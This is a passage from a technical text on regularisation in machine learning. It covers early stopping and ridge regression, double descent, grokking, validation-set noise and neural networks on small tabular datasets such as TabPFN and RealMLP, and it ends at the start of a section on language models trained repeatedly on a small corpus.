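The weight stops moving when the two terms cancel, at $w = \hat w\,L/(L+a)$. Ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared training error plus $a$ times the sum of squared weights, has the same solution. (This equivalence holds for ordinary gradient descent. Adam rescales every gradient, so weight decay and a penalty in the loss give different results there.)

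If $a = 1/t$, the ridge factor becomes $Lt/(1+Lt)$, and both factors depend only on $Lt$.

| $Lt$ | Early stopping, $1 - e^{-Lt}$ | Ridge with $a = 1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 1.8 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Early stopping always fits a little more than ridge does. The ratio of its factor to ridge's peaks at about 1.30, near $Lt = 1.8$.

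Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, used this to bound the error of early stopping relative to ridge with $a = 1/t$. In each direction, early stopping leaves no more signal unlearned than ridge, because $e^{-x} \le 1/(1+x)$, and its error from fitted noise is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. So the expected squared distance between the fitted and true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any training inputs, true weights and stopping time. For prediction error on new inputs, they proved the same bound only on average over true weights that point in random directions.

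In practice, early stopping and ridge regression are closer than that. When each uses its best setting, the average error of early stopping is 1 to 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio was 1.004.

Ridge does better on average because a single penalty can be best for every direction. For a direction with true coefficient $b$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best shrinkage factor is $L/(L+a)$ with $a = \sigma^2/(nb^2)$. If the true coefficients are equally large in all directions, the same $a$ is best for all of them. The best stopping time, $\ln(1 + L/a)/L$, still depends on $L$, so a single stopping time is a compromise between directions.

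Early stopping can beat ridge when the coefficients are unequal. In the earlier example of one strong and one weak direction, the lowest excess error is 0.057 with early stopping and 0.061 with ridge, compared with 0.550 after unlimited training. An exact formula from Ali and colleagues explains the difference. Stopping at time $t$ is the same as penalising each direction with strength $L/(e^{Lt} - 1)$. At $t = 3$ that is 0.05 for the strong direction and 0.33 for the weak one, whereas ridge penalises both equally.

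Early stopping also takes less compute to tune than weight decay, because one training run passes through every stopping time, while each value of the weight decay penalty requires a separate run.

### A tuned penalty and the peak over model size

A penalty limits the huge weights that a model near the interpolation threshold needs to fit the noise in its weakest directions.

Take the earlier linear model, with $p$ uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, $n$ examples and true weights whose squares add up to $r^2$. The typical squared weight is $r^2/p$, so the best penalty is

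$$a = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{p}{r^2} = \frac{g\,\sigma^2}{r^2}, \qquad g = \frac{p}{n}$$

With $n = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, this gives 0.18 for $p = 90$ and 0.22 for $p = 110$. The last column below uses the ridge formula of Ali and colleagues in the limit of large datasets.

| Parameters $p$ | Best penalty $a$ | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
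| 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 0.18 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.20 | no limit | 1.79 |
| 110 | 0.22 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The penalty removes the peak. At $p = 90$, the weakest direction alone adds almost 4 units of error without the penalty but only about 0.055 with it. Nearly all of that 0.055 comes from signal that the model no longer learns. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, since half or twice the best penalty gives an excess error of about 1.7 at $p = 90$.

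The error in the last column still rises with $p$ because, as before, each row describes a different problem. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied the more realistic case of a fixed problem and a growing model in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*. The inputs have many dimensions, and a model of size $d$ receives only a random $d$-dimensional projection of them. They proved that, with the best penalty for each size, the expected test error never rises as $d$ grows.

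They also proved that more data never hurts if the penalty is the best one. Their proof is short. With $d$ uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and true weights of squared length $r^2$, the expected test error under the best penalty is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{nL_j + c}\right), \qquad c = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{r^2}$$

where $L_j$ is the sample variance along direction $j$ and the sum runs over all $d$ directions. Adding one example to the dataset cannot lower any of the products $nL_j$, and $c$ does not depend on $n$, so no term in the sum can grow. The result holds for every true weight vector and for any number of examples and inputs, not only in the limit of large datasets. It also holds for any fixed penalty above the best one, so it is safer to penalise too much than too little if the aim is to avoid a peak.

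The guarantee fails for some other kinds of data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two inputs, only one of which is nonzero in each example. In 98% of examples the first input is nonzero and the target is exactly 1. In the other 2% the second is nonzero and the target is +20 or −20 at random. The best-tuned ridge regression has a slightly higher expected error with two training examples (above 8.179) than with one (below 8.157), because the noisy input needs a heavy penalty and the clean one does not. They conjectured but did not prove that more data never hurts for correlated Gaussian inputs, and numerical checks supported the conjecture.

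Beyond linear regression, they fitted random-features models with varying numbers of features to 500 examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Weakly penalised models had a peak in test error, and the best penalty removed it. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, for a million steps each. With little or no weight decay, test error showed double descent. When they picked the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased.

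No single weight decay value was best at every width. A fixed value can be too weak for widths near the interpolation threshold, which may be why test error still peaked in a run with weight decay and noisy labels in the 2019 deep double descent experiments.

### Several U-shaped curves in one training run

Early stopping assumes that test error has one minimum during training. In the 2019 experiments with added label noise, the test error of large networks fell, rose and fell again within a single run. Heckel and Yilmaz explained this pattern as the sum of several U-shaped curves in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020).

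In linear regression each direction has its own U-shaped error curve, and its minimum comes early if the direction is strong. Two curves with minima far apart can add up to a curve with two dips. Heckel and Yilmaz use an example with two inputs. The first has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1.5, and the second has variance 0.0225 and a true coefficient of 10, so they carry equal amounts of signal. The step size is 0.05. With $\sigma^2/n = 2$, their formula gives:

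| Step | Excess error, first input | Excess error, second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 15 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 3.23 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

By step 15 the model has learned most of the first input's signal, and by step 80 it has fitted that input's noise too. It learns the second input so slowly that the second input's signal only starts to matter after step 80. The error's second minimum is lower than its first, but someone who stops training when the error starts to rise never reaches it.

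Double descent over training time doesn't need an overparameterised model, since this model has two weights and the formula assumes many more examples than weights. That is a problem for the hypothesis that test error peaks when effective model complexity matches the number of examples. Heckel and Yilmaz also found that variance rose throughout training in a five-layer network, whereas in the theory of double descent over model size it rises and then falls.

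To fix this, they derived the step size for each input that puts every minimum at the same training step. In the example, this multiplies the second input's step size by about 44 and reduces the lowest excess error from 3.06 to 2.12.

In a deep network, different layers learn at different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz trained the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and calculated that, at the start of training, the weights that affect the predictions most were mostly in the last layer. That layer therefore learned much faster than the convolutional layers. When they lowered its step size, the second descent disappeared and the best test error during training improved. Lowering the step sizes of the later half of the layers in ResNet18 had a similar effect. Their theory covers only a very wide network with one hidden layer, where a sum of U-shaped terms bounds the test error from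 above.

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) built a linear model in which noise affects only the directions that gradient descent learns quickly. The model's test error shows double descent over training time only when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples and the noise exceeds a threshold. When the noise exceeds a second threshold, the first minimum in test error is the lower one.

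They then trained ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10, with 0% to 10% of the labels randomised and ten runs per setting. With clean labels, test error fell steadily at every width. The narrow networks (widths 4 and 32) showed little or no double descent at any noise level. At widths 64 (the standard) and 92, a small peak in test error appeared with 2.5% label noise and grew with more noise. Test error was lowest at the end of training for 2.5% to 5% noise at width 64 and for 2.5% to 7.5% at width 92. With 10% noise, it was lower at the first minimum than at the end of training for both widths.

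In these experiments, a rule that stops at the first rise lost accuracy only for wide networks with a few percent of wrong labels. On clean data there was no rise, and with many wrong labels the rule worked.

Stephenson and Lee also avoided the problem by using an approximate formula to set the last layer's weights, at any epoch, to the values they would reach after unlimited training on the current features. This removed the peak at every noise level from 0% to 40%, and test error was equal or lower. Heckel and Yilmaz had instead slowed the last layer's learning. With either method, the last layer no longer passes through its own U-shaped curve while the other layers are still learning.

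Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, make the same division between the last layer and the rest of the network. In the example of epoch-wise double descent they studied, the features got worse for a while and the last layer no longer matched them. They attribute this to non-standard training settings.

In grokking, validation performance recovers after a much longer delay. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems modulo 97, about 4,700 equations. It fitted them within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the remaining equations stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. They used no weight decay in that run, to make the delay as visible as possible. On another task, weight decay more than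 halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested a range of weight decay values on a modular task and reports no grokking at 0.01 or below. All ten runs grokked at each value from 0.1 to 1.0, after about 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. Only three of ten grokked at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and finds that too much decay prevents the network from fitting the data at all. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that the delay can occur without weight decay in a simplified model. The tasks in these experiments have an exact rule and no noise, and Power and colleagues saw the long delay mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network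 to learn the rule.

### Early stopping step by step

The usual procedure is:

1. Set aside a validation set, often 10% to 20% of the examples, in addition to the test set. For classification, keep the class proportions the same in each part, and calculate any rescaling of the inputs from the training part alone.
2. After every epoch, measure the loss on the validation set, and save a copy of the weights whenever it reaches a new low.
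3. Stop when the loss has not reached a new low for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience. With a patience of 20 and the lowest loss at epoch 37, training ends after epoch 57.
4. Restore the saved weights, here those from epoch 37.
5. Optionally, train a new network on the training and validation examples together for about the same length of time.

An early stopping rule can use a tolerance, the smallest drop in validation loss that counts as a new low. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), which models cloud cover, sets the tolerance to a fixed fraction of the validation loss measured after 50 preliminary steps, so the rule doesn't depend on the units of the target.

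The patience matters more. In the two-input example, the total error reaches its first minimum at step 15 and falls below that value only around step 350, so the patience would have to be about 335 steps for training to continue that long.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much a short patience lowers test scores. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets with at least 1,000 examples each, for up to 20,000 epochs, with 15% of the training data held out for validation. They chose an epoch either from the complete run or with a patience of 20. For each choice, they calculated the gap between its test score and the best test score of the whole run, as a share of the best score. The table shows the gap that 5% of runs exceeded, for networks trained with cross-entropy. The macro-F1 score gives rare classes the same weight as common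 ones.

| Test score | Validation measure | Complete run | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

Accuracy and macro-F1 were good at ranking the epochs of a finished run but bad at deciding when to end it. One likely reason is that these scores often stay the same for many epochs, and the patience rule doesn't count a tie as an improvement. On images, with a 50-layer network and cross-entropy training, the patience rule made little difference, and the choice of measure mattered more. Epochs chosen by validation cross-entropy had a 95th-percentile accuracy gap of 18.3%, compared with 1.8% for epochs chosen by accuracy from the complete run.

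These gaps are somewhat overstated, because the best test score of a long run is partly luck. A patience of 20 is very short for a run of up to 20,000 epochs, and Apicella and colleagues did not try other values. Still, for a small dataset, where training takes little compute, it makes sense to run well past the first rise and choose the epoch afterwards.

Refitting on all the data recovers the examples held out for validation, but it changes the best number of training steps. If the validation set was 20% of the data, the new training set is 25% larger, and the linear formula for the best stopping time gives a rough estimate that the best number of steps rises by between 0% and 25%. The rise is 17% in a direction where the signal equals the noise and 7% where the signal is 20 times the noise. Training for the same number of epochs as before takes 25% more steps, which is slightly too many,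 and the original number of steps is slightly too few.

The larger drawback is that no held-out data remain to check the new network, which may reach its best point at a different epoch because it starts from new random weights. An alternative is to train several networks, each with a different part of the data held out, and average their predictions. Every example then helps to train some of the networks, and each network has its own validation set.

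### How a small validation set picks the wrong epoch

Suppose a network's true accuracy is 82% at epoch 20 and 80% at epoch 60. Only the epoch-20 network is right on 6% of examples, and only the epoch-60 network is right on 4%. On 300 validation examples, epoch 20 leads by 6 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{300 \times 0.10} \approx 5.5$, so epoch 60 ties or comes out ahead about 16% of the time.

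| Validation examples | Chance that epoch 60 scores higher | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 10% |
| 300 | 12% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

A real run has many epochs to choose from, and each could score well by chance. Suppose one epoch has a true accuracy of 82%, ten others have 80%, and their chance errors are independent and of the size given above. With 300 validation examples, one of the ten worse epochs then scores highest about half the time, and the chosen network is on average 1 percentage point worse than the best one. Neighbouring epochs make many of the same mistakes, so the real probability of choosing a worse epoch is somewhat lower.

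Early stopping chooses the stopping point with the best validation score. As with any setting chosen on validation data, that score overestimates performance on new data, so *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recommends a separate test set.

A larger validation set reduces the noise but leaves fewer examples for training. With 1,000 examples, one can instead split the data five ways, train five networks, each with a different 200 examples held out, and average the five validation curves. The average uses all 1,000 examples for validation, so the epoch where it is lowest is a more reliable stopping point for the final training run.

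Tuning weight decay on the same validation set is subject to the same noise. A wrong choice often does little harm, though. In the linear example, halving or doubling the best penalty barely changed the error.

### Stopping without a validation set

Some stopping times can be calculated from the training data alone. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derived a rule for doing this in kernel regression trained by gradient descent. They proved that, for several classes of functions, the stopped model's error shrinks at the best possible rate as the dataset grows. In simulations, the rule compared well with one based on held-out data.

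Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, propose a more recent rule for linear models. It relies on an upper bound on the average absolute error on new data. Apart from a constant, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w\cdot x_i - y_i| \;+\; \frac{2C\,\|w\|}{\sqrt n}$$

where $C$ is the length of the longest possible input. During training the first term falls as the model fits its examples, and the second rises as the weights grow. The rule is to stop where the sum first stops falling. In a linear model the whole path of the weights has an exact formula, so one can calculate a safe lower estimate of this time without running gradient descent at all.

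The rule makes no assumption about the data distribution, but it finds when a bound is smallest, which may not be when the test error is smallest. It is also best suited to models with no more parameters than examples. Most networks trained on small datasets are larger than that, and their test error may fall again after the bound has started to rise. Hoang and colleagues get around this by applying the rule only to a linear last layer on top of features from a trained network, which they illustrate on handwritten digits. When trained on 1,000 examples, a last layer with 64 inputs and one output has far fewer weights than examples. The rule then gives a stopping time for that layer, but not for training the features.

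## Neural networks on small tabular datasets

A tabular dataset has one row per example and one column per property. In a bank's loan records, for example, each row is a customer and the columns include age, income and repayment history. Tables with a few hundred to ten thousand rows are common in medicine, finance and manufacturing, and a network trained on one can easily memorise it. For years, ensembles of decision trees usually predicted better than neural networks on tables of this size. The best results now come from networks that are already trained and make predictions on a new table without changing their weights.

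### Counting parameters against rows

The standard network for tables is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, used one with nine hidden layers of 512 units. They trained it on 60% of each table's rows and kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing. On a table with 1,000 rows, 20 numeric columns and two classes, the network's parameters are:

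| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 20 × 512 + 512 | 10,752 |
| Eight more hidden layers | 8 × (512 × 512 + 512) | 2,101,248 |
| Output layer | 512 × 2 + 2 | 1,026 |
| Total | | 2,113,026 |

That is about 3,500 parameters for each of the 600 training rows. A smaller network with three hidden layers of 256 units has 137,474 parameters, or 229 per row. A network with one hidden layer and one output would reach the interpolation threshold with about 27 hidden units, by the rule that the threshold comes at about one parameter per training example and output. Networks of the usual sizes are therefore far past the threshold on a table this small.

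For linear regression on 20 columns, 600 rows are plenty. By the earlier formula for uncorrelated inputs, fitting noise adds an excess error of 20/580, or about 3% of the noise variance. But columns often matter in combination, for example if high debt is a problem only for people with low incomes. Adding all 190 products of two columns gives 210 coefficients and raises the excess error to roughly 54% of the noise variance. Adding the 1,140 products of three columns as well gives 1,350 coefficients, more than there are rows, and the minimum-norm solution then misses more than half of the signal. A neural network has to learn which combinations matter from the same 600 rows.

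The columns also leave much of the label unexplained. On credit-g, a table of 1,000 loan applicants, the best of the eight methods Kadra and colleagues compared had a balanced accuracy of 74.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. A network that fits all the training labels probably memorises many that it could not have predicted from the columns. The validation set has only 200 rows, too few to rank epochs or settings reliably.

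### Combining many regularisers

Kadra and colleagues suspected that plain networks did badly on tabular data because they lacked regularisation. They kept the nine-layer network fixed and used an automatic search to choose, for each dataset, which of 13 regularisers to switch on and how strongly. The 13 included weight decay, dropout, skip connections, averaging the weights from several points in training, and training on blends of two rows. Each search took up to four days on 20 CPU cores. They then retrained the network with the best settings on the training and validation rows together.

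On 40 classification datasets, the regularised network beat the same network without regularisation 35 times. It beat a network with tuned dropout alone 30 times and tied with it twice. Against XGBoost, a widely used implementation of boosted trees, tuned under the same budget, it won 26 times, lost 12 times and tied twice. Its lead over XGBoost became statistically significant after about half an hour of search.

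The seven tables with fewer than 1,100 rows show where regularisation helped most. The entries are balanced accuracies on the test rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns, with the label | Plain network | Regularised network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrhythmia | 452 | 280 | 38.0% | 61.5% | 48.8% |
| cnae | 1,080 | 857 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 21 | 69.4% | 74.6% | 68.9% |
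| anneal | 898 | 39 | 84.1% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| australian | 690 | 15 | 86.3% | 87.1% | 89.7% |
| blood | 748 | 5 | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| vehicle | 846 | 19 | 83.8% | 82.6% | 75.0% |

The largest gains came on the two datasets with the most columns relative to rows. On the datasets with fewer than 20 columns, regularisation made almost no difference, and the plain network already beat XGBoost on two of the three. Kadra and colleagues used only one split of each dataset, though. With 200 test rows, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 3 percentage points, so a single row of this table is weak evidence. The 35 wins out of 40 are much stronger.

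### Why trees did better in 2022

A year later, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about trees in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They compared three tree ensembles with four networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows and about 400 random hyperparameter settings per model and dataset. The trees performed better at every search budget. Most of the gap remained on tables with only numeric columns, so categorical columns were not its main cause.

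The two studies are hard to compare. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out tables with fewer than about 3,000 rows or with more than one column per ten rows, which excludes the small, wide tables on which the regularised network gained most. They also excluded data from games and images, while the 40 datasets of Kadra and colleagues included chess positions and pictures of clothing. The random search by Grinsztajn and colleagues covered the usual settings of each model, while Kadra and colleagues tuned a combination of 13 regularisers.

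Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the datasets to find out what gave trees their advantage. They used a random forest to rank each table's columns by importance and removed the least important first. Removing up to half of the columns barely affected a boosted tree model. A model trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns carried little information. Removing them narrowed the gap between trees and a simple network with skip connections. The gap widened when they added columns of random Gaussian numbers unrelated to the target.

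The network's first layer helps explain this. Each hidden unit computes $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of all the columns. If someone rotates the table, replacing every row $x$ with $Qx$ for some rotation matrix $Q$, the unit computes $w \cdot Qx = (Q^{\top}w) \cdot x$. Plain gradient descent on the rotated table starting from $w$ therefore gives the same predictions as on the original table starting from $Q^{\top}w$. When the starting weights are random Gaussian numbers, those two starting points are equally likely, so the network predicts equally well, on average, whether its columns are age and income or two mixtures of them. A theorem by Andrew Ng shows that, in the worst case, any learner with this property needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Trees split on one column at a time, so they can ignore a useless column.

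Rotating the tables confirmed this. The simple network's accuracy did not change, while the other models lost accuracy, and the tree ensembles became less accurate than the networks. Each column in a table usually means something by itself, and rotation destroys that information.

In a third experiment, they smoothed the training targets so that similar rows had similar targets. Light smoothing clearly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the trees had been using sharp, irregular patterns that the networks had not learned. Gradient descent's preference for simple patterns protects a network against fitting noise, but it lowers its accuracy when the real signal is irregular.

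### RealMLP

Later networks for tables address these weaknesses. *Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024) introduced RealMLP, a perceptron with three hidden layers of 256 units and several modifications. Before the first layer, it multiplies each column by its own trainable factor, which has a higher learning rate than the other weights. This breaks the symmetry under rotation and lets the network reduce the influence of a useless column. A small separate network turns each value in a numeric column into four numbers, partly with cosines, so that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. RealMLP also smoothly compresses every column into the range from −3 to 3 to limit the effect of extreme values.

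Holzmüller and colleagues chose the default settings on 118 datasets and tested them on 90 others, so a user with 1,000 rows doesn't have to choose dozens of settings on 200 validation rows. Each run lasts 256 epochs, during which the learning rate rises and falls four times. At the end, the model returns to its weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error, or from the last such epoch if several tie.

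### How overfitted networks predict well together

Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, trained 32 perceptrons as one model and averaged their predictions. In each layer, member $i$ computes

$$s_i \odot \big(W(r_i \odot x)\big) + b_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. All members share the large matrix $W$, and each has its own short lists $r_i$, $s_i$ and $b_i$. With 512 units per layer, these lists add about 49,000 parameters for all 32 members to the 262,144 in $W$. The first $r_i$ starts as a random list of +1s and −1s, so each member receives the inputs with different signs flipped. This difference at the start is important, since removing only the first set of lists made the model worse.

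Gorishniy and colleagues trained a three-layer version of the ensemble on four datasets well past the best epoch. At the same training loss, the individual members had a higher test loss than an ordinary single network, so they were more overfitted, but the average of their predictions had a much lower test loss. Across 46 datasets, even the best single member was no better than a plain multilayer perceptron.

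An identity for squared error explains how this is possible. If $\bar f$ is the average of $K$ predictions $f_i$, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5, but the mean prediction of 10.5 has a squared error of only 0.25. Members that overfit in different directions have large errors that mostly cancel. Averaging can't remove errors that the members share. Because they all train on the same labels, a wrong label can pull every member's prediction the same way.

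Averaging also changes when training should stop. Gorishniy and colleagues compared two groups of 32 networks of the same design, neither with shared weights. They trained the networks in the first group separately, tuning and stopping each by its own validation score. They trained the second group in parallel and stopped when its average prediction was best. The second group did significantly better, probably because averaging removes part of the noise each network fits, so the group can keep training past the point where a single network should stop. Sharing weights improved the results further, apparently because it acts as a regulariser.

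Keeping only the ensemble members that worked best together on the validation data left about 9 of 32 on average and gave slightly worse test results than using all 32. The choice of members probably depended partly on luck in the validation set, a risk that averaging all of them avoids.

### TabPFN: a network that reads the table

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023 and the company Prior Labs now develops, needs no training on the user's data. It is a Transformer that learns in advance how to predict from tables in general:

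1. A program invents a random causal model, in which some variables determine others, and generates an artificial table from it.
2. The Transformer receives some rows with their labels and other rows without, and predicts the missing labels.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the Transformer's weights to improve those predictions, and the process repeats with other artificial tables.

After this pretraining, the weights stay fixed. The network takes the user's labelled rows and the new rows as input and outputs predictions for the new rows. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applied TabPFN to materials such as explosives, reports that this took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

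TabPFN does no gradient descent on the user's table, so there is no training run in which test loss could rise and no epoch to choose. Pretraining largely avoids the problem too, because it can use new artificial tables at every step. The sizes listed in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) suggest that parameter count is even less informative about overfitting for TabPFN than for ordinary networks.

| Version | Maximum rows | Maximum columns | Parameters |
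|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 to 13 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

On a table with 1,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 has 220,000 parameters per row, but none of them are fitted to those rows.

TabPFN can still follow noise in the training labels. For classification, TabPFN-3.5 computes its output by attention over those labels, which in effect gives a weighted average of them. This resembles the weighted sums that Curth and colleagues analysed, except that the weights also depend on the labels. If nearly all the weight falls on one similar row with a wrong label, the prediction is wrong too. Pretraining discourages this because copying single labels gives poor predictions on artificial tables that contain noise.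 By default, TabPFN-3.5 also averages eight predictions, each made from a different rearrangement of the table.

TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP seem to produce well-calibrated probabilities. On BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, *Beyond IID* (2026) tested whether correcting each model's probabilities after training improved its loss on problems with more than two classes. The correction lowered the loss of most models but raised it for TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP.

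### Results by number of rows

The main comparison of these methods is TabArena, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *TabArena* with 16 models and 51 datasets, which they selected by hand from 1,053. For each model they tuned, they tried up to 200 random settings in addition to the default, scored each by eight-fold cross-validation, and also averaged the predictions of several good settings. With only the best setting for each model, CatBoost, a boosted tree method, ranked first. With averaging, the top three were TabM, LightGBM (also a boosted tree method) and RealMLP.

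TabPFN-v2 already led by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 columns. Prior Labs gives more recent results from September 2026. The scores are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons. Each column of results has its own scale, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Elo, 500–10,000 rows (36 datasets) | Elo, 10,000–100,000 rows (15 datasets) | Training time per 1,000 rows, smaller tables |
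|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1824 | 2494 | 1.5 s |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1796 | 2293 | 2.1 s |
| TabFM | 1753 | 1986 | 15 s |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1572 | 1691 | 7 s |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1455 | 1608 | 3,772 s |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1372 | 1572 | 892 s |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1349 | 1600 | 1,739 s |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1311 | 1534 | 884 s |
| RealMLP, default settings | 1212 | 1264 | 16 s |

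TabFM is a similar pretrained model from Google, and the Thinking version of TabPFN-3.5 does additional computation for each table. The order of the top three on small tables is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, but all three clearly lead the models trained on the user's rows. By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 would beat the tuned RealMLP about 88% of the time. RealMLP depends heavily on tuning and averaging, which together add 243 points to its rating and take about an hour of computation per 1,000 rows.

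Elo counts wins regardless of margin. TabArena also reports the average percentage by which each model's error would fall if one switched to the best model for each dataset. On small tables this is 9.0% for TabPFN-3.5, 15.8% for the tuned RealMLP and 19.1% for the tuned XGBoost. So TabPFN-3.5 typically has a moderate advantage over well-tuned alternatives, including tree models.

TabArena has no tables with fewer than 500 training rows, while BeyondArena includes tables with as few as 100. In June 2026, pretrained models performed best on BeyondArena both for tables with 100 to 1,000 rows and for those with 1,000 to 10,000. Below 500 training rows, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times gave better test results than a single round of eight folds, because more repetitions make the choice of settings depend less on chance.

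On about 70% of all 142 datasets in the same benchmark, at least one pretrained model matched or beat every other kind of model. Pretrained models did clearly worse on 42 datasets, and a statistical analysis traced the gap to training sets of more than 100,000 rows and to test rows from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Three months later, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena's core set. Tuned and averaged perceptrons still led on large tables, grouped data and predictions about later periods, but on tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped data and later periods.

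These tests cover only models with fixed weights. Some users fine-tune a pretrained model on their own rows, which again means running gradient descent on a small dataset and risking overfitting. *Beyond IID* did not test fine-tuning, or any table with fewer than 100 training rows. The free licence for the TabPFN-3.5 weights doesn't allow commercial use in production.

### Double descent on real tables

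Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of double descent over network size on real tables. The closest experiments use linear regression. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) reports a peak in test loss on tables from the public UCI repository when the number of columns equals the number of training rows. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) describes the same kind of experiment on Boston Housing, which has 506 rows and 13 columns, and on a table of 1,030 concrete samples with 8 columns. The peak came from removing training rows until about as many remained as there were columns, or about 13 for Boston Housing. This confirms the linear theory on real data, but few people would train on 13 rows, and the model never changed size.

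Gorishniy and colleagues varied the size of TabM networks on real tables. They averaged the results over 17 medium-sized to large datasets and found that layers of 64 units, or a single layer, could be too small. This suggests that larger networks do better, but averaging over datasets would blur any peak in test error whose position differs from table to table. TabM also averages the predictions of 32 members, and such averaging shrinks the peak in other experiments. Johannsen's more recent width experiments used images. On handwritten digits, test accuracy rose from 95.4% at the width where the network first fitted all its training data to 96.9% at the largest width, without dropping in between.

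For the table of 600 training rows and 20 columns, the linear rule predicts a peak in test error near 27 hidden units, if the labels are noisy and training runs to completion. Comparing only widths of 128, 256 and 512 would miss it. A direct test would require training much narrower networks without early stopping and repeating the experiment over many random splits, because 200 test rows can't reliably show a rise of a few percentage points.

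## Language models trained repeatedly on a small text corpus

A corpus of 200 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, contains roughly 150 million words, about as many as 1,500 books of 100,000 words each. This is small for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which has seven parameters for every token. Training on such a corpus requires many passes through it, and after enough passes the model's loss on new text rises, as it does for other networks.

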